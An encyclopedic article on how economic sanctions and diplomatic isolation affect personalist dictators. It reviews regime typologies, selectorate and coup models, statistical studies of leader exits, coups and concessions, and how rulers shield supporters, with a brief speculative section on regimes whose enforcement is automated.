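# Sanctions and diplomatic isolation against one-person regimes whose enforcement is automated

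## Personalist rule, sanctions and the four ways pressure reaches a ruler

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that one or more governments place on another country or on people and firms within it. Diplomatic isolation restricts official contact. A government may withdraw its ambassador, cancel visits, refuse to recognise a ruler or vote to expel the country from an international body. Governments have long used both against dictators, sometimes hoping to bring the ruler down but often with smaller aims.

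Some dictators rule alone, with no party or officer corps that could overrule them. Several studies find these rulers more exposed to foreign pressure than other autocrats, though few of them fall to it in any given year. Much of their exposure comes from the people they have to pay. A ruler whose police and army consisted mostly of machines would have fewer people to pay. Whether sanctions could still hurt such a ruler depends on how sanctions work.

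### Who rules in a dictatorship

Political scientists often sort dictatorships as Geddes proposed in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999). In a military regime, such as Argentina's before 1983, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some influence on policy. In a single-party regime, one party controls policy and access to office, as the Institutional Revolutionary Party did in Mexico for most of the twentieth century. In a personalist regime, such as Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, office and its rewards are at one person's discretion. A personalist ruler may be an officer and may have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party can make decisions against the ruler's wishes.

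It takes research to tell a military strongman from a general who answers to other generals. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* classified 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Its coders answered factual questions, such as who controlled the security apparatus and whether the dictator had killed or jailed other officers. A rival dataset counts a regime as military if its ruler ever served in the armed forces, so it groups both kinds of general together.

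Monarchies cause a similar problem, because a finding about "personalist" rulers can rest partly on evidence from monarchies. Geddes left monarchies out in 1999, and the later dataset gives them their own type, but other researchers group them with personalist regimes when they study sanctions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, for example, write in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that personalist regimes and monarchies are more vulnerable to sanctions than military or single-party regimes because they have relied more on money from abroad.

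### Kinds of sanctions

Comprehensive sanctions restrict trade or finance for a whole economy, while targeted sanctions fall on named people, firms or sectors. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in 1966, on Southern Rhodesia, and seldom used them again until the 1990s. Since then it has created more than two dozen sets of measures, by the UN's count, and nearly all the recent ones are targeted. According to United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017), the Council has imposed no new comprehensive sanctions since 1994, and it lifted the last set, on Iraq, in 2003.

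Iraq did much to discredit the comprehensive kind. The embargo of August 1990 contributed to extreme food prices, famine and epidemics of cholera and typhoid, as Sejersen (2019) recounts in *Severing the lifelines of tyranny*, and Saddam Hussein's government still did not give way. Reformers wanted something that would hurt the people responsible and spare everyone else. The usual instruments are the asset freeze, which locks up whatever the target owns within the sender's jurisdiction and bars others from doing business with the target, and the travel ban, which denies the target a visa. (The "sender" is the government or organisation that imposes the sanctions.)

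In practice the two kinds overlap. A ban on a single commodity hurts everyone who makes a living from it. Banks that cannot tell whether a payment might benefit a listed person often refuse all business with the country, so a short list of names can affect a whole population.

Article 41 of the UN Charter, quoted in UN News' *UN sanctions*, allows the Security Council to order both the interruption of economic relations and the severance of diplomatic ones. Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions* lists diplomatic measures among the five main types of targeted sanction. These measures can be narrow. The Council once told all member states to close the Taliban's offices on their territory, and when it cut off UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, it exempted contacts with the parties to the peace process. The Council has used diplomatic measures less as comprehensive sanctions have declined, according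 to Trans-Lex, an online library of transnational law. Isolation alone takes no money from a ruler, so it has to work by changing what citizens, officials and foreign backers think of the ruler's prospects.

### Why a dictator depends on other people

The best-known account of this dependence is selectorate theory. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the winning coalition as the people who keep the ruler in power, and the selectorate as everyone who has some chance of joining that coalition. If enough coalition members defect to a rival and the ruler cannot replace them quickly, the ruler falls. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal adult suffrage, but by the paper's account Hussein needed the support of only the Republican Guard and a clan of close kinsmen.

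Rulers can win support with public goods, such as health care and the rule of law, or with private goods, such as money, posts, protection from prosecution and permission to steal. Political scientists call private goods given in return for loyalty "patronage". Patronage is more efficient when the coalition is small, because each supporter gets a large share.

A simple calculation shows why those supporters seldom leave. Suppose the ruler has a budget *M* and needs *W* supporters, who can be drawn from a selectorate of *S* people. A rival with the same budget could pay each member of a new coalition *M/W*. If the rival picks members at random, a defector has only a *W/S* chance of a place, so defection is worth *W/S* × *M/W*, or *M/S*. With 100 supporters and a selectorate of 10,000, the ruler can keep all 100 loyal for a little over 1 percent of the budget and keep the rest. Sanctions that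 halve the budget also halve what the rival can offer, so they don't change this comparison unless supporters expect the senders to lift the sanctions for a new ruler.

Geddes and her co-authors agree that this group matters, but they care less about its size than about whose interests it represents and how far its members can restrain the ruler. A personalist ruler's inner circle consists of the officers, officials and business figures whose support the ruler needs. By definition it restrains the ruler very little, but its members can leave or move against the ruler.

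A ruler's armed supporters are the most dangerous, because guards strong enough to protect the ruler are also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. This problem is known as the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite a count in which coups made up more than two-thirds of unconstitutional leadership changes in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

They also think the usual statement of the dilemma is wrong, because it leaves out the fact that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, a general gets a benefit *b*, between 0 and 1, under the existing order. Ruling in person is worth 1, and attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by *c*. Let *p* be the chance that the coup succeeds and *q* the chance that the general's army defeats whatever outside threat the government faces, foreign or domestic. Staying loyal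 is worth *bq*, and a coup is worth *pq* − *c*, so the general rebels only if *q*(*p* − *b*) is greater than *c*. A graver threat lowers *q* and so makes a coup less attractive. Suppose *p* is 0.75, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. Against a weak enemy, with *q* at 0.75, *q*(*p* − *b*) is about 0.26 and the general rebels. Against a strong one, with *q* at 0.25, it is about 0.09 and the general stays loyal. The dilemma returns when the ruler knows less about the threat than the general does. A ruler who arms for a big war that the general knows will be small gives the general both the means and a reason to rebel.

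In a model by Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, summarised in NBER's *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, an elite with a strong army must pay its soldiers "efficiency wages", high enough that a coup is not worth the risk, or make other concessions to them. A ruler can also fill the army with people who would have no future under anyone else. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* finds that such a personalist army represses ordinary opponents harder than a professional one would, and that the guardianship dilemma then disappears. The dilemma returns when a strong revolutionary movement pushes the ruler towards a professional army, which is more likely to stage a coup.

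### Four routes from sanctions to a ruler

Sanctions can force a ruler from office only indirectly. Sejersen argues that they work by changing the interests and capacities of the ruler's supporters, whom he divides into the public, the elites and foreign backers. This section divides foreign support into money and goods, because different people control them, so pressure can reach a ruler by four routes: the public, the elites, foreign money and foreign goods.

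The elite route puts pressure on the ruler's inner circle. When the European Union imposed targeted sanctions on members of Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe in February 2002, it gave those listed a personal reason to want a different policy or a different president. The route works only if enough of them refuse an order, defect or join a plot. Senders sometimes hope for less. Sejersen finds that they tend to list officials they see as champions of the offending policy, expecting the ruler to purge them, in which case the ruler makes the decision.

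Hardship can also turn the public against a ruler, which was one hope behind the embargo on Iraq. But protesters seldom remove a ruler alone. The outcome usually depends on whether commanders order the police or soldiers to break up the crowd, and whether they obey. Tunisia was not under sanctions, but its 2011 uprising shows that protesters also need help from inside the regime. After weeks of protest, Zine Ben Ali fled that January, and officers and civilian officials who had supported him then cooperated in dismantling the regime.

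Pressure on a ruler's revenue starts abroad, with buyers, banks and allied governments. Sejersen finds that sanctions on Belarus left its government unable to credibly threaten to abandon its main foreign backer, which weakened its position in bargaining for that backer's support. The more a sender traded with the target before sanctions, the more it can take away. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions succeeded almost half the time where trade with the sender had exceeded 10 percent of the target's GDP, compared with about a third of the time overall.

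However, an empty treasury removes a ruler only if someone who has gone unpaid decides to stop serving. Geddes made much the same point in 1999, arguing that personalist regimes rarely split from within unless economic disaster destroys the material rewards that keep supporters loyal.

An arms embargo that keeps spare parts from an air force is a clear example of the supply route. Whether the parts arrive depends on manufacturers, shippers, customs officers and smugglers. If they do not arrive, the aircraft stay on the ground however loyal the pilots are, and nobody inside the country has to change sides.

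### What counts as success

Those who impose sanctions may want to remove the ruler, win a policy change (concession) or reduce the ruler's means (constraint). Much of the disagreement over whether sanctions work comes from confusing these aims. Biersteker and van Bergeijk separate coercion, which covers the first two, from constraint, and add signalling, the use of sanctions to show that a target has broken an international norm. They report that in the UN cases studied by the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group, sanctions meant to coerce were effective 10 percent of the time and those meant to constrain or signal 27 percent.

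The 10 percent represents only five of 50 episodes, and even those cannot be credited to sanctions alone. United Nations University finds that diplomacy or mediation accompanied 97 percent of UN sanctions, and the threat or use of force accompanied 62 percent.

Sejersen points out that concessions are a poor measure of pressure, because a ruler who thinks a policy is essential to survival will refuse to change it however painful the pressure becomes. Personalist rulers have unusual reason to think this way. In data from Geddes and colleagues, 69 percent of them were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power, compared with 37 percent of dominant-party leaders. Biersteker and van Bergeijk observe that officials who fear for their lives if they comply will gamble on holding out. A sender that openly seeks a ruler's removal may therefore find concessions harder to get.

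Across all dictatorships, the regime survives the dictator's departure about half the time. But personalist regimes usually end when the ruler loses power, so the ruler's removal is a fair measure of the regime's end, though another dictatorship may follow.

### Automated enforcement

Automated enforcement means surveillance, policing and armed force that machines carry out with few or no human enforcers. No regime has fully automated its enforcement. Dictators use cameras, software and drones, but they still need people to make arrests, command forces and maintain the equipment. All the evidence on how sanctions affect dictators therefore comes from regimes that rely on human enforcers, and any claim about an automated regime is an inference from that evidence.

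Some writers argue that advanced AI would end a ruler's dependence on people altogether. We can examine this claim by asking, for each of the four routes, whether the ruler could do without the people involved. A machine could, in principle, replace an officer who might defect or a policeman who might refuse to fire. It is less obvious that a machine could replace the foreign customer who buys the ruler's oil or the foreign factory that makes the machine's parts.

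## Statistical studies of whether sanctions remove personalist rulers

If sanctions work by draining the money that keeps supporters loyal, rulers under sanctions should lose office more often than other rulers do. Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, tested this on a large panel of countries over many years and found that economic pressure destabilises the leaders it targets. Marinov also argued that sanctions can win concessions only if they threaten a leader's hold on office, because a secure leader has little reason to give way.

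By this argument, a leader who feels the threat and concedes in time may stay in office for years and be counted as a survivor. Counts of exits can therefore understate the pressure on leaders, but they are still the right measure for a sender who wants the ruler gone.

Marinov's estimate was an average over many kinds of government. There is less evidence on whether personalist rulers are more vulnerable to sanctions than that average.

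### A doubled risk that most rulers survive

Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010), in *Dealing with tyranny*, asked whether the effect of sanctions depends on the type of dictatorship. Their data cover 2,807 country-years (one country in one year) of authoritarian rule between 1960 and 1997. For personalist rulers and monarchs, the annual risk of losing office was 4.27 percent without sanctions and 9.29 percent under them. For leaders of single-party regimes, the risk was nearly the same with or without sanctions.

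Escribà-Folch and Wright had expected this difference because personalist rulers and monarchs depend more on foreign revenue, such as aid and taxes on trade. They use budget data to support their claim that single-party and military regimes are better able to raise more tax at home and spend it on supporters and police.

Senders do not pick their targets at random, so another version of the test accounts for selection. In that version, the estimated yearly risk for personalist rulers and monarchs is 5.1 percent without sanctions and 9.3 percent with them, a gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 5 before the adjustment.

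In any one year, more than 90 percent of sanctioned rulers in this group stay in office, but they face the risk again every year. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of lasting ten years is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. This is about 65 percent when *r* is 4.27 percent, and about 38 percent when *r* is 9.29 percent. With the figures corrected for selection, the chances are 59 and 38 percent.

On the corrected figures, if 100 such rulers were kept under sanctions for a decade, about 62 would be gone by the end. Most of them, about 41, would have fallen within the decade without sanctions, so sanctions would account for the other 21. The claims that sanctions rarely topple a dictator and that they nearly double the risk can both be right, because the first is about a particular ruler in a particular year and the second compares sanctioned rulers with unsanctioned ones.

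How these rulers left office is less clear. Escribà-Folch and Wright separate regular exits, such as resignations and lost elections, from irregular ones, such as coups, revolts and assassinations. Their evidence is stronger for regular exits than for coups. That fits poorly with the idea that unpaid generals turn on the ruler, but doesn't rule it out. A ruler whose inner circle has issued an ultimatum may well announce a retirement, which a coder working from public records would have to enter as a regular exit.

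The estimate also pools personalist rulers with monarchs. If monarchs respond to sanctions differently, the figure for personalist rulers alone could be higher or lower than 9.3 percent.

### Rulers who were already in trouble

Licht (2015) argues that weak data and modelling choices may have inflated the earlier estimates. Licht found a much smaller effect in a sample of 885 leaders who held office between 1971 and 2004, and concluded that sanctions seldom destabilise the leaders they target.

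The studies disagree partly about what counts as losing office. Licht counted an exit as a failure only if it showed that the leader had lost political support. A ruler who retires on schedule and hands power to a chosen heir has left office without being removed.

Stricter coding doesn't necessarily reduce the estimated effect, however. Suppose that two in 100 rulers retire voluntarily each year, with or without sanctions. If a researcher wrongly counts those retirements as failures, the measured risk rises by 2 points in both groups. The gap between the groups stays the same, and the ratio falls. Loose coding exaggerates the effect of sanctions only if such departures are more common among sanctioned rulers. This could happen if senders often impose sanctions during a transition already under way, for example over the conduct of an election in which the ruler is not standing.

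The more serious problem is that sanctioned rulers may have been weaker to begin with. In an invented example, 100 shaky rulers each have a 10 percent yearly risk of losing power, and 100 secure rulers each have a 4 percent risk. Sanctions don't change these risks, but senders prefer targets that look ready to fall, so they sanction 80 of the shaky rulers and 20 of the secure ones. The expected yearly exit rate is then 8.8 percent among the 100 sanctioned rulers (8 shaky plus 0.8 secure) and 5.2 percent among the 100 unsanctioned rulers (2 shaky plus 3.2 secure). The gap of 3.6 points is not far from the one that Escribà-Folch and Wright report, and it comes entirely from the choice of targets.

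Licht accounts for leaders' different risks of losing office before sanctions, so that an insecure sanctioned leader is compared with an insecure unsanctioned one. Escribà-Folch and Wright also corrected for selection, and most of the gap they found remained. Careful corrections can disagree because each depends on assumptions about how senders choose targets, or on signs of weakness that have been measured. Economic decline is easy to measure, but a foreign ministry may also act on information that no dataset will include, such as an embassy's report that the defence minister has stopped returning the president's calls.

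Selection can also hide a real effect. Licht rightly treats threats of sanctions separately from imposed sanctions. Some rulers give in when threatened. Those who hold out until sanctions are imposed probably include many with good reason to think they can survive them, so a study of imposed sanctions alone covers a group that is unusually hard to remove.

*Political relations, leader stability, and economic coercion* examines how senders weigh the concession they want against the effect the pressure may have on the target leader's future in office. A sender might spare a friendly ruler because sanctions could bring him down, and press a hostile one for the same reason. If so, the bias depends on which governments the sender is friendly with, and it could differ from one decade to the next.

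Licht's conclusion and the estimate for personalist rulers may also both be roughly correct, because Licht's conclusion is about targeted leaders in general. *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, 2026) lists 309 sanctions episodes between 1990 and 2018, of which 110, or 36 percent, were aimed at regimes classed simply as personalist. If sanctions added 4.2 points to the yearly risk of those rulers and nothing to anyone else's, the average increase over all targets would be about 1.5 points, which a study of leaders in general could fairly call modest.

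So sanctions could still affect personalist rulers even if their average effect on leaders is small. But the small average effect is a reason to doubt the reported doubling, because the flaws Licht identifies in earlier work would inflate an estimate for personalist rulers just as easily as one for leaders in general.

### Coups since the Cold War

A coup is the most direct evidence that armed supporters have turned against a ruler. Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, studied coups in 156 countries between 1972 and 2013. The data cover 5,219 country-years, 1,057 of them under sanctions, and include 183 coups, or about 3.5 per 100 country-years. Of these coups, 86 succeeded.

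Like McMahon and Slantchev, Langer assumes that plotters weigh life under the present ruler against what they expect to gain from a coup. Sanctions can change this comparison in either direction. They may reduce what the ruler can pay, which makes life under that ruler worse. But they may also rally officers behind the ruler, and they enrich local producers whose goods replace banned imports and who then have something to lose.

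The estimates concern Western sanctions, meaning those of the United States or European Union countries. Langer could say little about UN sanctions, because only five coups in the data followed them. Coups often trigger sanctions, so Langer related coups in each year to sanctions in the year before to reduce the risk of confusing cause and effect.

Over the whole period, Western sanctions were associated with an increase of 2 percentage points in the yearly probability of a coup. When Langer added controls for the level of democracy, human rights and armed conflict, the increase shrank to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For successful coups, the increase shrank from 2 points to about 1.1, and the evidence for the smaller figure is weak.

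Langer treats the larger and smaller figures as upper and lower bounds because the controls may remove part of the true effect. Sanctions can change how a government treats its opponents, for example. That is a fair point about human rights, but a civil war can lead to both sanctions and a coup without the sanctions contributing to the coup. To the extent that this happens, the estimate with controls is better.

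Langer found no significant effect for the Cold War years of 1972 to 1991. For the post-Cold War years of 1992 to 2013, with all the political controls included, Western sanctions added 1.7 percentage points to the yearly probability of a coup and 2.1 points to that of a successful coup. Excluding democracies from the sample raised these estimates to 3.6 and 4.1 points.

In Langer's estimates, sanctions add more successful coups than coups of all kinds. This could happen if sanctions turned some failures into successes, perhaps because fewer units would fight for the ruler. The method may also be responsible. The estimates leave out years and regions with no coup of the relevant kind, so the two figures come from different samples, with 2,076 country-years for all coups and 1,577 for successful ones.

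The split at 1991 also helps explain why Escribà-Folch and Wright's earlier study found a weaker result for coups than for its other outcomes. Most of the years they examined fall in the Cold War, when Langer finds no sign that sanctions encouraged coups. The two studies therefore agree more than their main conclusions suggest.

Langer concludes that personalist regimes are particularly prone to coups under sanctions. Langer inferred this by removing one type of regime at a time from the sample and seeing how the effect changed, rather than by estimating the effect for personalist regimes directly. The table gives the results for 1992 to 2013, in percentage points of yearly probability.

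| Sample | All coups | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|
| All regimes | 1.7 (0.8) | 2.1 (0.8) |
| Without personalist regimes | 1.0 (1.1) | 1.7 (0.9) |
| Without military regimes | 1.3 (0.7) | 2.7 (1.1) |
| Without single-party regimes | 1.5 (0.9) | 2.4 (0.9) |
| Without democracies | 3.6 (1.6) | 4.1 (1.8) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure how much an estimate is likely to vary from sample to sample. An estimate much smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

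Langer's conclusion rests on the finding that when personalist regimes are excluded, the effect on all coups drops from 1.7 points to 1 point and is no longer statistically significant. But the effect also stops being significant when single-party regimes are excluded, and nobody thinks those are especially fragile. Excluding any large group makes an estimate noisier, and excluding personalist regimes shrinks the sample by a quarter. The drop is also smaller than the standard error of either figure. For successful coups, Langer finds no substantial difference between types of dictatorship. The table fits the idea that personalist rulers are more exposed to coups, but it would look much the same if they were no more exposed than other dictators.

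The result on timing is somewhat firmer. In a further test on the full period, Langer allowed the effect to change as sanctions went on. It began at 4.2 points and fell by about 0.7 points a year, which would bring it to zero after six years. Rulers may learn to adapt, or the most vulnerable may fall early, which would lower the average risk among those who remain even if nobody adapted. Either way, the ten-year survival figures given earlier probably place too little of the risk in the early years, because they assume that every year is equally dangerous.

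Langer uses the same test to check whether coups were already becoming more common in the three years before sanctions, finds no significant rise, and takes this as support for a causal reading. The estimate is a fall of 0.5 points, but its standard error is 1.6 points, so the data are compatible with an earlier rise of 2 points, enough to explain a good part of the later effect.

The sender's goal also made some difference. Leaving out sanctions meant to destabilise the regime lowers the post-1991 effect on coups to 1.4 points, while leaving out only those meant to improve human rights raises it to 2.9 points. Plotters have more to gain when the sender has made clear that it objects to the ruler, because a successor can then hope for relief from sanctions. But senders who want a ruler gone also have good reason to impose sanctions when they think a coup is near, and these figures cannot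 separate the two explanations.

### Concessions by type of regime

Some sanctioned dictators stay in power but change the disputed policy. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2023, later reissued by the Banque de France) examined whether the target conceded at least part of the sender's demands in each of 309 episodes. They deliberately chose this low threshold, and they do not claim that sanctions alone produced the concessions.

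Their model uses regime type and income per head to estimate the chance of a concession. At an income of $3,000 per head, the coefficients imply a chance of about 76 percent for a democracy, 62 percent for a personalist regime, 43 percent for a military regime and 36 percent for a single-party regime. The ranking is consistent with the idea that a ruler with a narrow, paid following concedes more readily than a party does. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti report that a 2017 study by Dursun Peksen, which used different sanctions data, likewise found personalist regimes about as responsive to pressure as democracies, and military and single-party regimes less so.

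Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti's results show more firmly that single-party regimes resist sanctions than that personalist regimes are vulnerable to them. Their model compares each regime type with a leftover group, mostly regimes that the main dataset does not classify. Single-party and military regimes conceded significantly less often than that group, while personalist regimes conceded about as often. They accept that this evidence is not enough to rank personalist regimes. Regime type and income together account for only about an eighth of the variation in outcomes, so whether a ruler gives way depends mostly on other factors.

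Military regimes resist sanctions in the data of Geddes and her colleagues, but not in the rival dataset, which groups juntas with military strongmen. This difference would be expected if juntas withstand sanctions and strongmen do not.

Only six of the 309 episodes were against monarchies, so the estimates for them are unstable. Depending on which other variables the model includes, monarchies appear more likely than the comparison group to concede, less likely, or about equally likely. When the sanction is a suspension of aid, they appear extremely resistant. These results cover concessions, not whether rulers leave office, but they are a reason to be wary of any estimate that treats monarchs and personalist rulers as one group.

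The effect of foreign money is more complicated than the patronage theory suggests. Each additional $1,000 of income per head in the target country went with a drop of about 1.5 points in the chance of a concession. But when Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti looked only at suspensions of aid, wealth gave no such protection. They explain the difference by how easily a ruler can replace lost trade or aid. Traders in third countries will step in to make a profit, but a new donor needs a political reason to spend money.

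One of their findings is evidence against the idea that dependence on foreign money makes rulers pliable. Countries that received more aid conceded less often, by 10 to 14 points for each extra billion dollars a year. The study doesn't establish why. A government with many donors may be able to manage without one, or donors may go easy on the countries they have invested in most.

The results for personalist rule may also reflect differences in political openness. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2026) find in *Aid Sanctions and Hybrid Regimes*, a companion paper on the same episodes, that hybrid regimes yield to sanctions more than closed dictatorships do. Hybrid regimes hold contested elections but tilt them and violate civil rights. The chance of a concession rises with political openness. A country ten points higher on the paper's 21-point scale (−10 for the most autocratic regimes, +10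 for the most democratic) is about 15 percentage points more likely to concede. A personalist ruler who tolerates an opposition press and a parliament may therefore be more exposed to sanctions than one who has closed both, though both rulers would be classified as personalist.

The sender imposed sanctions in all of these episodes. Comparing them shows which targets were more likely to give way, but without a group of unsanctioned countries, it cannot show how many targets would have changed course without sanctions.

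Studies can treat the same events very differently, as the case of Malawi shows. Hastings Banda had ruled since independence in 1964 and had bought the support of ministers and members of parliament with stakes in tobacco and sugar. Protests spread in March 1992 after Catholic bishops called for more freedom. Donors suspended aid in April and May. The currency lost 22 percent of its value, the economy shrank by more than 7 percent, and Banda sought help from China and North Korea without success. In October he announced a referendum on multiparty politics, and in May 1994 he lost an election and handed over power peacefully.

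In Banda's case, a study of concessions would record a success in 1992, a study of exits would record a regular exit two years later, and a study of coups would record nothing. Because the protests came before the aid cut, none could show how much Banda would have conceded without it.

### Few rulers and fewer falls

Even in a dataset with thousands of country-years, the strength of the evidence depends on how many rulers fell. Suppose a dataset contains 200 years of personalist rule under sanctions. A yearly risk of 5.1 percent would produce about 10 exits, and a risk of 9.3 percent about 19. Chance alone would often move either count by three or four. If a stricter coder classified five of the 19 exits as ordinary retirements, more than half of the gap would disappear. With 50 years of data, the expected counts would be two or three exits and four or five, too few for any statistical method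 to show much.

Those years are also not independent of one another. A ruler who spends 20 years under sanctions contributes 20 country-years, all shaped by the same army, neighbours and oil fields. A few such rulers can lower the measured risk, and a cluster of collapses within a few years can raise it.

The effect of sanctions is also hard to separate from the effects of the mediation and military threats that often accompany them. A ruler who loses power while under sanctions may have faced a domestic opposition that was growing before the sanctions began.

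On balance, the evidence suggests that sanctions add some risk of removal for personalist rulers. Escribà-Folch and Wright find this extra risk in their data on rulers' exits from office, and the pattern of concessions is consistent with it. Langer's findings on coups since 1991 suggest extra risk for dictators in general. The 9.3 percent figure is better read as a high estimate than a middle one, because the most plausible coding and selection errors would inflate it.

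None of these studies observed what happened between the sanctions and the ruler's fall. They infer from the type of regime that the loss of patronage brought the ruler down. The same fall could have happened because officers went unpaid, police refused to disperse a crowd or a foreign patron withdrew support.

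## How rulers shield supporters from sanctions: budgets, firms and smuggling

Sanctions take money and goods from a country, but the ruler has much control over who goes without. A ruler who loses $100 million in foreign aid can stop paying the presidential guard or stop building hospitals. Shielding means using public money, contracts or smuggling to spare supporters these losses. It leaves traces in budgets, company accounts and customs records, so researchers can see part of what happens between the start of sanctions and a ruler's survival or fall.

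### What sanctioned governments cut

Escribà-Folch and Wright compared dictatorships' budgets with and without sanctions. Under sanctions, personalist regimes lose aid and revenue from trade taxes. Their capital spending, such as on roads, buildings and equipment, falls from 8.29 percent of GDP to 3.27 percent. Their rulers try to protect subsidies and transfers, which they can direct to particular people. Single-party and military regimes under sanctions instead raise taxes and spend more.

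A personalist ruler takes little immediate risk by cutting investment. If the government cancels a road, the people who would have used it are scattered and may never have heard of the plan. But an officer notices the same month if his usual payment doesn't arrive.

Still, the cut may not have been the ruler's choice. Donors pay for many of the dams and schools in poor countries' capital budgets, so construction stops when they suspend aid, whatever the ruler wants. "Subsidies and transfers" can also include cheap fuel for a whole city as well as a grant to a minister's company, and rulers don't protect all of this spending. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria cut subsidies on oil products while under sanctions, which raised the cost of living for ordinary Syrians (von Soest 2023, *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure*).

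In *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Babak RezaeeDaryakenari used Iranian household surveys from 1991 to 2021 and found that poorer families suffered most when sanctions tightened. Many replaced red meat with bread. Richer households, which he thinks were probably closer to the state, hardly changed what they ate. But rich families anywhere can keep buying meat in a recession, so the surveys show that the burden was unequal but not that the government arranged it.

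### More repression with less money

Escribà-Folch and Wright also find that repression rises most in personalist regimes. A ruler who can no longer afford someone's support may try intimidation instead. But where enforcement isn't automated, this takes police and soldiers who also want to be paid, and the ruler comes to depend on them more as money runs short.

Von Soest cites Dursun Peksen's argument that personalist regimes are less able to suppress dissent once sanctions begin because their institutions are weak. This seems to point the other way, but both claims can be true, since a government may arrest and kill more people than before and still control less of the country. Measures of repression record abuses, which can rise because a government is losing control.

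Von Soest notes that sanctioned governments also blame the senders for shortages, look for new trading partners, impose sanctions of their own and try to influence opinion in Western countries. Scarcity may leave a ruler with less to give away, but it can also strengthen the ruler's hold on supporters. When fuel and foreign currency run short, the government decides who gets them, and it can withdraw a subsidy from anyone who complains.

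### When compensation is cheap

A ruler who wants to compensate the targets of sanctions has to take the money from someone else, and some of it gets lost on the way. Davis (2019), in *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution*, built a model around that loss. It divides a country into an elite and everyone else, and each group starts with income *y*. Targeted sanctions of severity *x* take *bx* from the elite. The ruler can tax everyone else at a rate τ and pass the money to the elite, but only a fraction θ of it arrives. The ruler picks the tax rate that maximises

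α log(*y* − *bx* + τθ*y*) + log(*y*(1 − τ)).

Here α, which is greater than 1, is the weight the ruler gives to the elite compared with everyone else. The logarithms mean that an extra dollar matters more to a group that has less. The best tax rate is

τ = (αθ − 1)/(θ(1 + α)) + *bx*/(θ*y*(1 + α)).

The term before the plus sign is the tax the ruler would impose without sanctions, and the term after it is the increase that sanctions cause. If the whole expression is negative, the ruler imposes no tax.

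Broad sanctions of the same severity cost the country *cx*, split equally between the two groups. Davis assumes that *c* is greater than *b*, because a sender does more damage when it doesn't have to single anyone out.

Suppose the elite and everyone else each start with 100, and the ruler gives the elite a weight of 3. Targeted sanctions take 20 from the elite, and broad sanctions take 15 from each group. The table shows what each group has after the ruler moves money between them.

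| Share of each transfer that arrives | No sanctions (elite / others) | Targeted sanctions | Broad sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 150 / 50 | 135 / 45 | 127.5 / 42.5 |
| 50 percent | 112.5 / 75 | 97.5 / 65 | 95.6 / 63.8 |
| 25 percent | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 85 / 85 |

If nothing is lost in transfers, the ruler splits the country's resources three to one between the elite and everyone else, whomever the sanctions hit. Targeted sanctions that take 20 from the elite therefore leave it only 15 worse off, because the ruler shifts the other 5 onto everyone else. Broad sanctions hurt both groups more. If three-quarters of each transfer is lost, the ruler stops compensating the elite, which bears the full 20. Only then are targeted sanctions stronger than broad ones in this example.

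Davis concludes that senders should use targeted sanctions against governments that find it hard to move money between groups, and broad sanctions against those that find it easy. The model can't show whether either kind works, because Davis assumes that severe enough sanctions always win the concession.

Von Soest notes that personalist regimes often lack the means to collect taxes on a large scale. Davis's model therefore gives one reason they might be more vulnerable to sanctions than party regimes. But a ruler with few tax collectors can still take from the general population by cancelling its roads and clinics, and perhaps less of the money goes missing that way. A government can only cancel a project once, though, so if capital spending is already down to about 3 percent of GDP, there isn't much left to cut.

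Davis's own example is North Korea, where sanctions imposed from November 2016 banned exports that earned money for the leadership, such as coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles. Many other North Koreans lived by trading in informal markets, which the state struggled to tax. According to a Japanese journalist with contacts in the country, the sanctions fell hardest on the 20 to 30 percent of people who relied on state pay and rations, and a vegetable seller could earn in a day what many officers earned in a month. In negotiations with the United States, North Korean officials asked for relief from the sanctions imposed since 2016 but not from the older ones.

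This supports Davis's claim that Kim Jong Un couldn't easily pass on the cost. It is weaker evidence that the inner circle suffered, since a quarter of the population is far more than Kim needs to stay in power. He could have kept a few thousand families comfortable while ordinary officers went short. Von Soest puts North Korea among the isolated and repressive targets that sanctions can hardly affect.

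### Sanctioned Russian firms, 2014 to 2020

Vladimir Putin's Russia, which many scholars class as personalist, has a much stronger tax system than North Korea, and its companies publish accounts. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union froze the assets of named people and firms. They also restricted lending and some technology exports to large banks, energy companies and arms makers.

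In April 2014, about a month after sanctions began, the Russian state gave the sanctioned Bank Rossiya the sole contract to service the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. VTB, another sanctioned bank, asked for $5.4 billion of state capital to offset its losses.

Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, tried to measure how common such help was. They compared sanctioned firms and their subsidiaries with about 78,000 others in the same countries and industries between 2012 and 2016. They subtracted the change in the unsanctioned firms from the change in the sanctioned ones, so that an industry-wide shock such as a fall in the oil price wouldn't count as an effect of sanctions. On average, sanctioned firms lost about a quarter of their revenue, half of their assets and a third of their employees relative to the others.

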